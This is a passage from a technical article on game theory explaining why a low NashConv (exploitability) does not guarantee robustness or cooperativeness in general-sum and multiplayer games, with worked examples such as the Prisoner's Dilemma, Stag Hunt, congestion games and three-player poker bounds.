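# Why low NashConv does not certify robustness or cooperativeness in general-sum games

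## What NashConv measures

Researchers in game theory and multi-agent machine learning use NashConv to measure how close a set of strategies is to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. To calculate it, they find how much each player could gain by switching to its best available strategy while the others keep theirs, then add up the gains. A total of zero means that no player can gain by switching alone.

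NashConv comes from research on poker and similar two-player games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. In these games, a low value also guarantees that each player's strategy is nearly as safe as any strategy can be, whatever the opponent does, so many papers call NashConv, or a rescaled version of it, "exploitability". In trading, driving, negotiation and teamwork, players can gain or lose together. NashConv can still be computed for such games, and zero still means that no player can gain by switching strategy alone, but a low value no longer guarantees safety. A set of strategies with a NashConv of zero can be bad for every player, and an agent using one of those strategies can do badly with a different partner.

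### Games, policies and equilibria

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. A game may last a single simultaneous move, as in rock-paper-scissors, or many turns with hidden cards, as in poker. Machine-learning researchers usually call a strategy a *policy*, meaning one player's complete rule for how to act in every situation that player could face. A policy can include random choices, such as bluffing one time in three with a particular hand.

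A *profile* is a list of policies, one for each player. It determines each player's expected payoff, even if the game or the policies involve chance. Usually, π denotes the profile, πᵢ player i's policy, π₋ᵢ the other players' policies, and uᵢ(π) player i's expected payoff. This payoff depends on π₋ᵢ as well as πᵢ.

A *best response* to π₋ᵢ is a policy that earns player i as much as any policy can against those opponents, and there may be several. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Many games have more than one.

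How to read a NashConv value depends mostly on how the players' payoffs relate to each other. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software library for research on games, gives the standard classification. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, and in a constant-sum game they always add up to some other fixed number, which makes no strategic difference. In a game of identical interest all players receive the same payoff. A general-sum game has no constraint on the sum, so the players may be partly rivals and partly partners.

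Matching pennies is one of the smallest zero-sum games. Two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 to Column if they differ.

### The formula and its name

For a profile π, the definition is

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Each bracket is player i's *deviation gain*, the most that player i could add to its payoff by changing policy while the others keep theirs. A deviation gain cannot be negative, because the player can always keep its current policy. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every gain is zero, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If no player's gain exceeds some small number ε, the profile is an *ε-equilibrium*.

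Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads. Row earns 1 and cannot do better. Column earns −1 but could earn 1 by showing tails, a gain of 2, so NashConv is 2. If both players instead choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can raise its expected payoff of 0 by changing strategy, so NashConv is 0.

NashConv calculates each player's gain from switching policies while the other players' policies stay fixed. When Column tries tails, for example, Row keeps playing heads. The other players neither anticipate the switch nor react to it, and two players never switch together. The result describes the whole profile rather than any single policy in it, because replacing one policy can change every player's gain. NashConv is also measured in units of payoff, so doubling the stakes of a poker game doubles its NashConv even if everyone plays the same way.

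Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named the quantity NashConv in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, though they noted that poker researchers already used it widely. Optimisation researchers have an older name for the same sum, the Nikaido–Isoda potential. The 2017 paper mainly presents a training method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a pool of policies by training new best responses to mixtures of the old ones. They tested it on two- and three-player Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, one private card per player, one public card and two rounds of betting. A computer can work out exact best responses in a game this small, so they could plot NashConv during training.

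They wrote that one can interpret the value as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. The formula compares payoffs and doesn't measure how much the policies themselves differ from equilibrium policies. "Conv" presumably stands for convergence, since two years later, in *OpenSpiel*, Lanctot and colleagues described NashConv as a common metric for how fast algorithms converge to equilibria.

The 2017 experiments show how closely exploitability was tied to the zero-sum setting. The learning environment offered every agent all three poker actions at every turn, legal or not, and an illegal choice gave the agent a payoff of −14, one chip worse than the worst possible loss. That penalty made the game general-sum, so Lanctot and colleagues removed the illegal moves from the agents' policies and computed exploitability on the original zero-sum game.

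### One word for several quantities

In the 2017 paper, exploitability was the two-player name for NashConv, the full sum. The *OpenSpiel* paper divides the sum by the number of players, and gives that definition only for two-player constant-sum games. Both conventions remained in use. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) re-ran the library's algorithms to see whether they matched the published results. They had to allow for the possibility that the original papers might have reported either figure, and chose the halved one. *RSD-Poker* (2026) also sets exploitability equal to half of NashConv, and describes this as a convention.

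Other recent papers average the gains over any number of players. Fan and Farina (2026) do this for n-player zero-sum games in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Others use only the largest single gain, as Ganzfried (2026) does in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*.

The sum, the average and the maximum are all zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, so the choice between them matters only at other profiles. In a two-player game, a reported exploitability of 0.1 means a NashConv of 0.1 if the paper uses the sum, 0.2 if it uses the average, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if it uses the maximum. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that an average of ε between two players guarantees only a 2ε-equilibrium, since one player may hold the entire gain.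 In matching pennies with both players on heads, for example, the average gain is 1, but Column holds the entire gain of 2. Fan and Farina give the corresponding bound of nε for n players.

The sum of the players' gains is a smoother function than the maximum, and so easier to minimise. For this reason Ganzfried has the algorithm minimise the sum, while still treating the maximum as the proper measure. In three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, where each player holds one card and there is a single round of betting, minimising the sum reduced the largest gain to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when the algorithm minimised the largest gain directly.

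Ganzfried notes in a footnote to the same paper that exploitability is traditionally defined only for a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. Every such game has a *value*, the payoff that a player can secure by playing perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is that value minus what the strategy earns against its worst possible opponent. Ganzfried then defines the exploitability of a two-player profile as the larger of its two strategies' exploitabilities, and extends the idea to many players as the largest deviation gain of any player.

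The extension does not quite match the original definition, even in matching pennies. That game has a value of 0, and a player who always shows heads earns −1 against an opponent who exploits it. If both players always show heads, each strategy therefore has an exploitability of 1, so the larger of the two is also 1, but the largest deviation gain is 2. The original definition evaluates one player's strategy against the worst possible opponent, whereas the extension evaluates a whole profile by letting one player deviate while the opponents' strategies stay fixed.

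Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use "exploitability" for both performance against a worst-case opponent and distance from equilibrium. This is justified because they consider only two-player zero-sum games, where the shortfalls and the deviation gains add up to the same total (1 + 1 and 0 + 2 in the example just given). Outside those games the two senses are no longer equivalent, but papers often still use the same word. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) gives each side its own payoff matrix and does not require the payoffs to sum to zero, yet it uses "exploitability" for the larger of the two deviation gains.

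Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, write that lower exploitability reflects greater worst-case robustness. That is fair for the games on which they measured it (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice), at least in their usual two-player forms. But their formula, an average of deviation gains, can be applied to games with any number of players and any payoffs, and for most of those games the claim would not hold.

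### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how NashConv works in a general-sum game, where payoffs need not sum to zero. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Under mutual defection, a player who switched to cooperating would fall from 1 to 0, so neither can gain and NashConv is 0. If Row defects while Column cooperates, Row gets 5 and would get only 3 by cooperating, so Row can't gain. Column gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so NashConv is 1. Under mutual cooperation, each player gets 3 and could get 5 by defecting. Each could therefore gain 2, and NashConv is 4.

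| Row, Column | Payoffs | Total payoff | Row's gain | Column's gain | Sum (NashConv) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking these three profiles from lowest to highest NashConv orders them from worst outcome to best. Using the average or maximum of the players' deviation gains instead of the sum gives the same order.

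Randomising does not help either. Say that Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q. Defecting earns Row 1 + 4q on average and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting is always better, by 1 + q. Row forgoes that amount with probability p, which makes Row's deviation gain p(1 + q). Column's is q(1 + p) by the same reasoning, and so

NashConv = p + q + 2pq

while the two payoffs together come to 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. If either player becomes more likely to cooperate and the other stays the same, both expressions go up. NashConv reaches zero only where p and q are both zero. A training procedure that drives it all the way down in this game must end at mutual defection, whatever it passes through on the way.

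Mutual cooperation scores 4 because each player would earn 2 more by defecting, and a researcher can correctly conclude from this score that the profile is unstable. The score does not measure *cooperativeness*, a tendency to reach outcomes that are good for all players where such outcomes exist, judged here by total payoff.

### Two questions

The defector in this example is at least safe. It gets 1 against another defector and 5 against a cooperator, so no partner can push it below 1. In other games, an equilibrium can be good for both players but unsafe with other partners. Two drivers who both keep left are in a good equilibrium, but either would do badly on meeting a driver who keeps right. The left-hand driver lacks *robustness*, which means keeping one's payoff when paired with partners other than those in the evaluated profile.

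NashConv measures whether any player in a given strategy profile could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. It does not measure how well a trained agent, or all the players, would do if the agent had other partners.

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues measured the NashConv of their Leduc poker agents and, separately, how well the agents played against fixed opponents: one that moved at random and two versions of a strong poker strategy. They compared their PSRO agents with a rival method, neural fictitious self-play, in which agents learn to respond to their opponents' average past play. In the two-player game, neural fictitious self-play ended with the lower NashConv, but the PSRO agents did better against the fixed opponents.

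## Games in which low NashConv does guarantee something

To explain that split result, Lanctot and colleagues suggested that neural fictitious self-play was computing a safe equilibrium, while the PSRO agents may have given up some precision for the ability to adapt to varied opponents. In two-player poker, "safe" has an exact meaning and can be measured with NashConv. Even against an opponent that knows its policy in full, an agent's expected payoff can fall below the value of the game by at most the NashConv of the profile that policy came from.

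### Two-player zero-sum games

The proof is four lines long and needs three pairs of numbers for a profile π = (π₁, π₂):

- B₁ is the most that player 1 could earn against π₂, and B₂ is the most that player 2 could earn against π₁.
- L₁ is the lowest payoff player 1 can end up with if it keeps π₁ and player 2 may do anything. L₂ is the same for player 2 when it keeps π₂.
- v₁ is player 1's *security value*, the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee itself whatever the other player does, and v₂ is player 2's.

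The difference v₁ − L₁ is player 1's shortfall: how much worse its policy does in the worst case than the safest policy available. Then

NashConv(π) = [B₁ − u₁(π)] + [B₂ − u₂(π)]

= B₁ + B₂

= −L₂ − L₁

= (v₁ − L₁) + (v₂ − L₂)

The first line is the definition. The second follows because the payoffs cancel: u₁(π) and u₂(π) add up to zero, so both drop out.

The third line holds because the game is zero-sum. Player 2's best response to π₁ earns B₂ and leaves player 1 with the lowest payoff possible under π₁, so B₂ = −L₁. Likewise, B₁ = −L₂.

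The last line holds because the game has a single value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players may randomise, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff player 2 can hold it to. So v₂ = −v₁, and adding v₁ + v₂ to the line doesn't change it because the sum is zero.

Neither shortfall can be negative, because no policy guarantees more than the security value. The shortfalls add up to NashConv, so neither can exceed it. Therefore L₁ ≥ v₁ − NashConv(π), and the same bound holds for player 2. The argument works for any two-player constant-sum game, with the constant in place of zero.

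The second fact implies that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the safety of a player's policy shows up in the opponent's deviation gain rather than the player's own. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper beats rock for 3 points and the other two wins earn 1. Its equilibrium policy is to play rock one time in five, paper one time in five, and scissors three times in five. Suppose player 2 does this while player 1 picks all three equally often. Every choice earns player 1 an average of 0 against that policy, so player 1's deviation gain is 0. Player 2 could earn 2/3 per round by always playing paper, so NashConv is 2/3, all of it from player 2's deviation gain. But the shortfall of 2/3 belongs to player 1, because player 1's policy is the one an opponent can exploit.

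Matching pennies without randomisation shows what the third fact adds. A player who must commit to heads or tails can guarantee itself only −1, so both security values are −1 and no longer sum to zero. If both players show heads, neither gets less than −1, but NashConv is 2. The inequality still holds, but the two totals no longer match, and being close to the best guarantee means very little because that guarantee is the worst payoff in the game.

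Because the value cancels, NashConv can be computed without knowing it. Timbers and colleagues point out that finding the value of a game is in general as hard as solving the game, whereas NashConv requires only two best responses. In two-player Texas hold'em, for example, one player must bet half a unit before the cards are dealt and the other must bet a full unit. A policy that always folds therefore has worst-case losses of half a unit in one seat and a full unit in the other, so −L₁ − L₂ is 1.5, which is the NashConv Timbers and colleagues list for it. The calculation doesn't require knowing what perfect play would earn in either seat. A policy that always calls has a NashConv of 2.33, and one that acts at random has a NashConv of 8.80.

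Match results can hide this kind of weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it lost to a strong poker policy by 0.72 per game. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a policy that acts at random. Averaged over the two seats, a worst-case opponent would win about 2.4 per game from the agent, more than three times what the strong policy won. Exploitability can also hide differences in playing strength. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess agent that loses to one particular line of play is just as exploitable as an agent that always resigns.

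In these games, low NashConv also gives a guarantee for agents that weren't trained together. Suppose player 1 uses π₁ from one profile, π, and player 2 uses σ₂ from another, σ, which may come from a different training run. Player 1 gets at least v₁ − NashConv(π), which π₁ guarantees, and at most v₁ + NashConv(σ), which σ₂ guarantees. If both NashConv values are small, the result is close to the value of the game.

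### Two definitions with one total

Lanctot and colleagues define NashConv as the first line of the proof, the sum of deviation gains, while Timbers and colleagues define it as the last line, the sum of shortfalls from the game value. Abe and colleagues define exploitability as the second line, the sum of the two best-response payoffs. The three definitions are equivalent in two-player zero-sum games.

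Outside those games, a player can have a shortfall even when NashConv is zero. Different equilibria can pay a player different amounts, so the game may have no single value, and the nearest equivalent to a shortfall compares L₁ with player 1's security value. Suppose the two drivers who both keep left each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. A driver who chooses a side at random is guaranteed 1/2 on average, while one who always keeps left is guaranteed nothing. Each driver therefore falls short by 1/2, although neither can gain by switching.

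| Game and profile | Sum of deviation gains | Sum of best-response payoffs | Sum of shortfalls from security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, both show heads | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Driving, both keep left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Total deviation gains exceed total shortfalls when both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but are smaller than total shortfalls in the road example, so neither total bounds the other, even roughly. In these games, the sum of best-response payoffs is also no longer zero at an equilibrium, so it cannot be used to test for one.

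Much of the confusion about NashConv probably starts when someone learns what the number means from a paper that defines it by shortfalls, then computes it with software that adds up deviation gains. This mismatch is harmless in two-player poker, but in the drivers' case it leads them to mistake a zero for a guarantee of safety with any partner.

### A third player

Adding a player is enough to break the guarantee, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. To measure the damage, MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define the *vulnerability* of player i in a profile π as

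Vulᵢ(π, S) = uᵢ(π) − min over π₋ᵢ′ in S of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ′)

This is what player i earns in the evaluated profile, minus the least it could earn if it kept its policy and the others changed theirs. S, the set of policies the others might use, can contain every policy available to them or only those they might plausibly have learned. MacQueen and Wright assume that the others choose independently, without a shared signal to coordinate their random choices.

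In a two-player constant-sum game, player 1's vulnerability to an arbitrary opponent equals player 2's deviation gain, and vice versa. Each player's vulnerability in an ε-equilibrium is therefore at most ε.

MacQueen and Wright then construct a three-player game, Offense-Defense, where this link fails completely. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. A successful attack takes some amount β from its target and gives it to the attacker. Attacks on player 0 succeed only if player 0 relaxes. Players 1 and 2 block each other if they attack each other, but a player who is busy attacking player 0 has no protection against the other. These are the payoffs, leaving out cases that only swap players 1 and 2:

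| Player 0 | Player 1 attacks | Player 2 attacks | Payoffs to 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxes | player 2 | player 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| relaxes | player 0 | player 1 | −β, 0, β |
| relaxes | player 0 | player 0 | −2β, β, β |
| defends | player 2 | player 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| defends | player 0 | player 1 | 0, −β, β |
| defends | player 0 | player 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium, so its NashConv is 0. Player 0 gains nothing by defending when nobody is attacking it. If player 1 attacked player 0, it would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, leaving its payoff at 0, and the same holds for player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while it keeps relaxing, player 0 loses 2β. Since β can be any size while NashConv stays at 0, no multiple of NashConv can bound this loss.

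The payoffs still sum to zero in every row, but one player's loss is no longer always the gain of the player who caused it. In the second row, player 1 switches alone and gains nothing, while player 0 loses β and player 2 gains it. With only two players, a switch that gains nothing for one cannot make the other lose. In the third row, players 1 and 2 each gain β by switching together, but NashConv only counts gains from one player switching alone.

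Player 0 also had a safe option, which was to defend. The fourth row, in which it does so, is also an equilibrium with a NashConv of 0, and player 0's vulnerability there is 0 as well. The two equilibria have the same NashConv and give every player the same payoff, so a researcher could not use either figure to choose which of player 0's policies to deploy.

### Games that nearly split into pairs

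MacQueen and Wright also identify conditions under which the guarantee holds. They start with *polymatrix games*, in which each player picks one strategy, uses it in separate two-player games against some or all of the others, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the total payoff over all players is constant, the game is a constant-sum polymatrix game. This structure alone is not enough, because Offense-Defense has it and the guarantee fails there.

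The missing condition is *subgame stability*. In the first row of the table, player 1 has no reason to change its strategy in the game as a whole, but only because it fears player 2. If it cared only about its contest with player 0, it would attack and gain β. A game is subgame stable to within γ if, in any equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ by changing its strategy in any one of its pairwise games, taken separately.

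Under both conditions, the two-player proof applies to each pair of players. In a polymatrix game, player i's opponents don't need to coordinate to hurt it, because each can do its worst in its own pairwise game. The worst case for player i is therefore the sum of its pairwise worst cases. Each pairwise game has two players and a constant sum, so player i can lose at most γ in it. With n players, vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense, γ is β and there are two opponents, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly the loss that player 0 can suffer.

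Few games split into pairs exactly. MacQueen and Wright therefore let δ be the largest difference between any player's real payoff and its payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates the real one. Their general bound is

Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The approximation error counts twice, once for the payoff in the evaluated profile and once for the payoff in the worst case. Subgame stability must also hold at near-equilibria, because an equilibrium of the real game is only a near-equilibrium of the approximation.

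MacQueen and Wright state the result for policies produced by low-regret learning, but the proof uses only the small pairwise gains. The result therefore also covers a profile with a NashConv of ε, if the game is exactly polymatrix and constant-sum and every ε-equilibrium has pairwise gains of at most γ. Computing NashConv gives ε, but finding γ and δ requires studying the game, and a tiny ε does not make either of them small.

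For small games, MacQueen and Wright give linear programs that compute both numbers. They also prove a version of the bound that considers only policies that self-play (training against copies of oneself) could produce. Their example is a card game called Bad Card, in which a player with a bad card who stays in wins only if both opponents fold. Because this prize depends on two opponents at once, no sum of pairwise payoffs can reproduce it. But folding a good card is never sensible, and learners stop doing it. Removing those folds leaves exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game.

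They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker with an eight-card deck. They used the learning algorithm CFR+, which plays against itself repeatedly and shifts towards the actions it should have taken more often. They ran it 900 times from different random starting points and divided the resulting profiles into 30 sets of 30. For each set, they fitted a constant-sum polymatrix game to the payoffs when policies from different runs played each other.

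The fit was close, with δ averaging 0.009 and γ averaging 0.004. The largest values in any set were 0.021 and 0.009. With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 on average. MacQueen and Wright also measured the vulnerability directly, by matching each policy against the others in its set and recording the largest loss. The bound was between 1.89 and 3.05 times the measured vulnerability, and 2.51 times on average, so the measured vulnerability was around 0.01 in a game where the ante is 1 chip.

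NashConv would also have been low in these experiments, because no player in any CFR+ profile could gain more than 0.013 by deviating. Earlier researchers had found a gain of 0.130 with the older CFR algorithm after 100 million iterations and concluded that such methods did not reach equilibrium in this game. But when MacQueen and Wright also ran the older algorithm, no player could gain more than 0.017 after 10,000 iterations.

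This is good evidence that three-player Leduc is a forgiving game for agents that learned it in similar ways, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar opponents in general. The opponents were other runs of the same algorithm, and they played fairly similarly. On a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap), the most dissimilar pair in a set scored between 0.21 and 0.26. A hostile opponent, or two colluding opponents, would be a harder test. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the same structure explains why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold'em, but that game is too large for them to check.

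The method does at least produce a high bound in a game where agents are vulnerable. In a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where separately trained agents often misunderstand each other's signals, δ was 0.5 and the bound was about 1. Payoffs in that game run from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the measured vulnerability was also about 1.

### Smooth games and total welfare

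A different guarantee, on the total payoff, holds in some general-sum games with any number of players. It comes from research on the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost the players could achieve together. Here it is simpler to work with costs that players want to keep low, such as travel times. Cᵢ(π) is player i's cost, and C(π) is the sum over all players.

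Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, noticed that many proofs in this area follow one template. He calls a game (λ, μ)-*smooth* if, for any two profiles π and π*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(π*) + μ C(π)

The left side sums the cost each player would incur by switching alone to its part of π* while the others keep playing π. If λ and μ are small, no player's costs depend too heavily on what the others do.

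Now let π* be the best profile for the group and π any profile at all. A player's cost in π exceeds what it would pay after switching to πᵢ* by at most its deviation gain. Adding this up over all players gives

C(π) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) + NashConv(π) ≤ λ C(π*) + μ C(π) + NashConv(π)

and, provided μ is less than 1, rearranging gives

C(π) ≤ [λ / (1 − μ)] C(π*) + NashConv(π) / (1 − μ)

Roughgarden derives this inequality using each player's improvement from switching to πᵢ*. The version here uses the deviation gain instead, which is at least as large. The last term is proportional to NashConv, so it is zero at an equilibrium. The proof uses the sum of the players' gains rather than their maximum, and NashConv is that sum.

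Road traffic provides an example. In a *congestion game* with linear costs, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each road rises in a straight line with the number of players using it. Suppose a road has z users under π and y users under π*. Any player who switches to it finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself, and y players will try the switch. For all whole numbers y and z from zero up,

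y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Applying this road by road shows that every such game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total delay in any profile is therefore at most 2.5 times the minimum, plus 1.5 times its NashConv.

Three drivers and six roads are enough to reach the limit. The roads are h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the delay on each equals the number of drivers using it. Driver 1's short route is h₁ and g₁, and its long route is h₂, h₃ and g₂. The other drivers' routes follow the same pattern, with the numbers wrapping from 3 back to 1. If everyone takes the short route, each road has one user, so each driver's delay is 2 and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long route, each h road carries two drivers and each g road carries one, so each driver's delay is 5 and the total is 15. A driver who switched back alone would find two others on its h road and one on its g road, for a delay of 3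 + 2 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so NashConv is 0, but the total delay is 2.5 times the minimum.

Roughgarden's theorem on approximate equilibria measures the gains from switching as percentages instead. If no player's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be after that player's best switch, total cost in a congestion game with linear costs is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) times the minimum. This factor is about 2.9 for ε = 0.1, and the formula gives no bound for ε ≥ 2. The additive version suits NashConv better, because NashConv is a sum of payoff gains. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the additive version also covers approximate coarse correlated equilibria, the outcomes that low-regret learners approach.

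The same template works with payoffs in place of costs. If W(π) is total welfare and the sum of the switchers' payoffs is at least λW(π*) − μW(π), then

W(π) ≥ [λ / (1 + μ)] W(π*) − NashConv(π) / (1 + μ)

One of Roughgarden's applications is to simultaneous second-price auctions, where the highest bidder for each item pays the second-highest bid. If an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more they already have, and nobody bids more than the items are worth to them, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the greatest possible welfare. Welfare here includes the sellers' revenue, so the guarantee can hold even when a bidder ends up with nothing.

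The strength of such a bound depends on λ and μ, and for some games no useful values exist. The Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier satisfies the payoff condition, but the best guarantee is one third of the maximum total payoff, which mutual defection achieves (2 out of 6). Every other outcome has a higher total, so the guarantee rules out nothing. If each player's payoff for mutual defection fell from 1 to 0.1, NashConv at mutual defection would still be 0, but the guaranteed fraction would drop to one thirtieth.

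Roughgarden also describes network formation games, in which players pay to build links and suffer an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Switching one player to its part of the ideal network can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ work. Researchers have used other methods to prove good bounds for exact equilibria in some of these games, but those proofs rely on more than the absence of profitable switches to π*, so the bounds do not automatically extend to profiles with small NashConv.

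Even where the constants are good, the bound applies to the group's total, not to each player. In the example with three drivers, everyone taking the short route is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone to the long route would raise its delay from 2 to 6. It is the equilibrium with the lowest total delay. Suppose driver 1 learned the short route in that equilibrium and then meets two drivers who learned the long one. Driver 1 now shares h₁ with both of them and g₁ with one, so its delay rises from 2 in training to 5. NashConv for the new combination is 4, since each of the other two could save 2 by switching. The total delay is 16, which is within the welfare bound of 2.5 × 6 + 1.5 × 4 = 21 even though driver 1's delay is two and a half times what it was in training.

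## Uncooperative outcomes with zero NashConv

In the three-driver game, one equilibrium had 2.5 times the minimum delay, but Roughgarden's bound rules out anything worse. In games without a useful bound like this, an equilibrium can leave the players with almost none of the payoff they could have had.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes problems of cooperation as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. Two agents can be in this situation even when their NashConv is 0.

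### The Stag Hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a stag hunt in which each hunter has to stay at his post, but would leave without scruple if a hare ran past. Game theorists turned the story into a game. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) calls it a prototype of the social contract. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, whatever the other does. If both choose stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

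| Row, Column | Payoffs | Row's gain | Column's gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hare, hare | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stag, hare | 0, 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

When both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from a payoff of 3 to 0. Each would gain 1 if they switched together, but NashConv counts only gains from switching alone. Both hunting hare is therefore an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero, the same as both hunting stag.

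NashConv also doesn't depend on how much the hunters give up. If a hare were worth only 0.01, a hunter who switched alone from hare to stag would lose 0.01. Two hare hunters would therefore still have a NashConv of 0, while earning one four-hundredth of what they would get by hunting stag together.

Reducing NashConv step by step doesn't lead from the worse equilibrium to the better one either. Suppose both hunters start at hare and raise their probability q of choosing stag together. Until q reaches 3/4, hare remains the better choice for each of them, and

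NashConv = 2q(3 − 4q)

As the probability q that each hunter hunts stag rises from 0, NashConv climbs to 1.125 at q = 3/8, where each hunter's expected payoff has dropped from 3 to about 2.44. NashConv returns to 0 at q = 3/4, a third equilibrium in which the hunters randomise and still earn only 3 each. After a smaller rise, it reaches 0 again when both always hunt stag. A training method that started with both hunting hare and accepted only changes that lowered NashConv would therefore stay there.

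Learning algorithms can converge to uncooperative equilibria. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) ran four standard algorithms on a Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.5 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 0.8 and the stag hunter gets 0.1. All four algorithms converged to both players hunting hare, which gives a total payoff of 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both hunting stag.

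The starting point explains much of this. Three of the four algorithms began by choosing each action half the time, and against a partner who does that, hare earns 0.65 on average and stag 0.55. The same start would favour stag under different payoffs, such as those in the first version above if a hare were worth less than 2. The experiment therefore shows that learners can settle in a bad equilibrium, which NashConv would not reveal, but not that they generally do.

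Hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 3, the game's security value, while a player who hunts stag gets nothing if the other hunts hare. The equilibrium in which both hunt stag is better but riskier, and NashConv is 0 at both equilibria.

### Four pairs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection has a NashConv of 0. Repeating the game adds better equilibria, because players can respond to their partner's earlier moves, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

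Suppose the game has no fixed end, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1. A patient player has a δ close to 1. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be another round. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ gives an average per round, so a player who gets 3 in every round averages 3. The stage payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A deviation now means switching to any other policy for the whole repeated game.

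Two unconditional defectors each earn 1 per round. A player who cooperated in any round would get 0 instead of 1 in that round, and the partner would still defect afterward. Neither player can gain by deviating, so NashConv is 0 for every δ.

**Two grim-trigger players** cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. They earn 3 each. A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, for an average of

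5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ

This is no better than 3 if δ is at least 1/2, so NashConv is 0 for players who are at least that patient.

Two unconditional cooperators also earn 3 each, but either could earn 5 by defecting in every round, because the other would keep cooperating. Each has a deviation gain of 2 per round, so NashConv is 4 per round.

**An agent that cooperates in every round can also be in equilibrium with a partner that defects in every second round.** Both follow this schedule as long as the other does. If either departs from it, both defect forever. The agent is most tempted to depart in a round when the partner is due to cooperate. If it sticks to the schedule it will get 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an average of 3/(1 + δ). If it defects it gets 5 once and then 1 forever. Staying is at least as good when

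3/(1 + δ) ≥ 5 − 4δ

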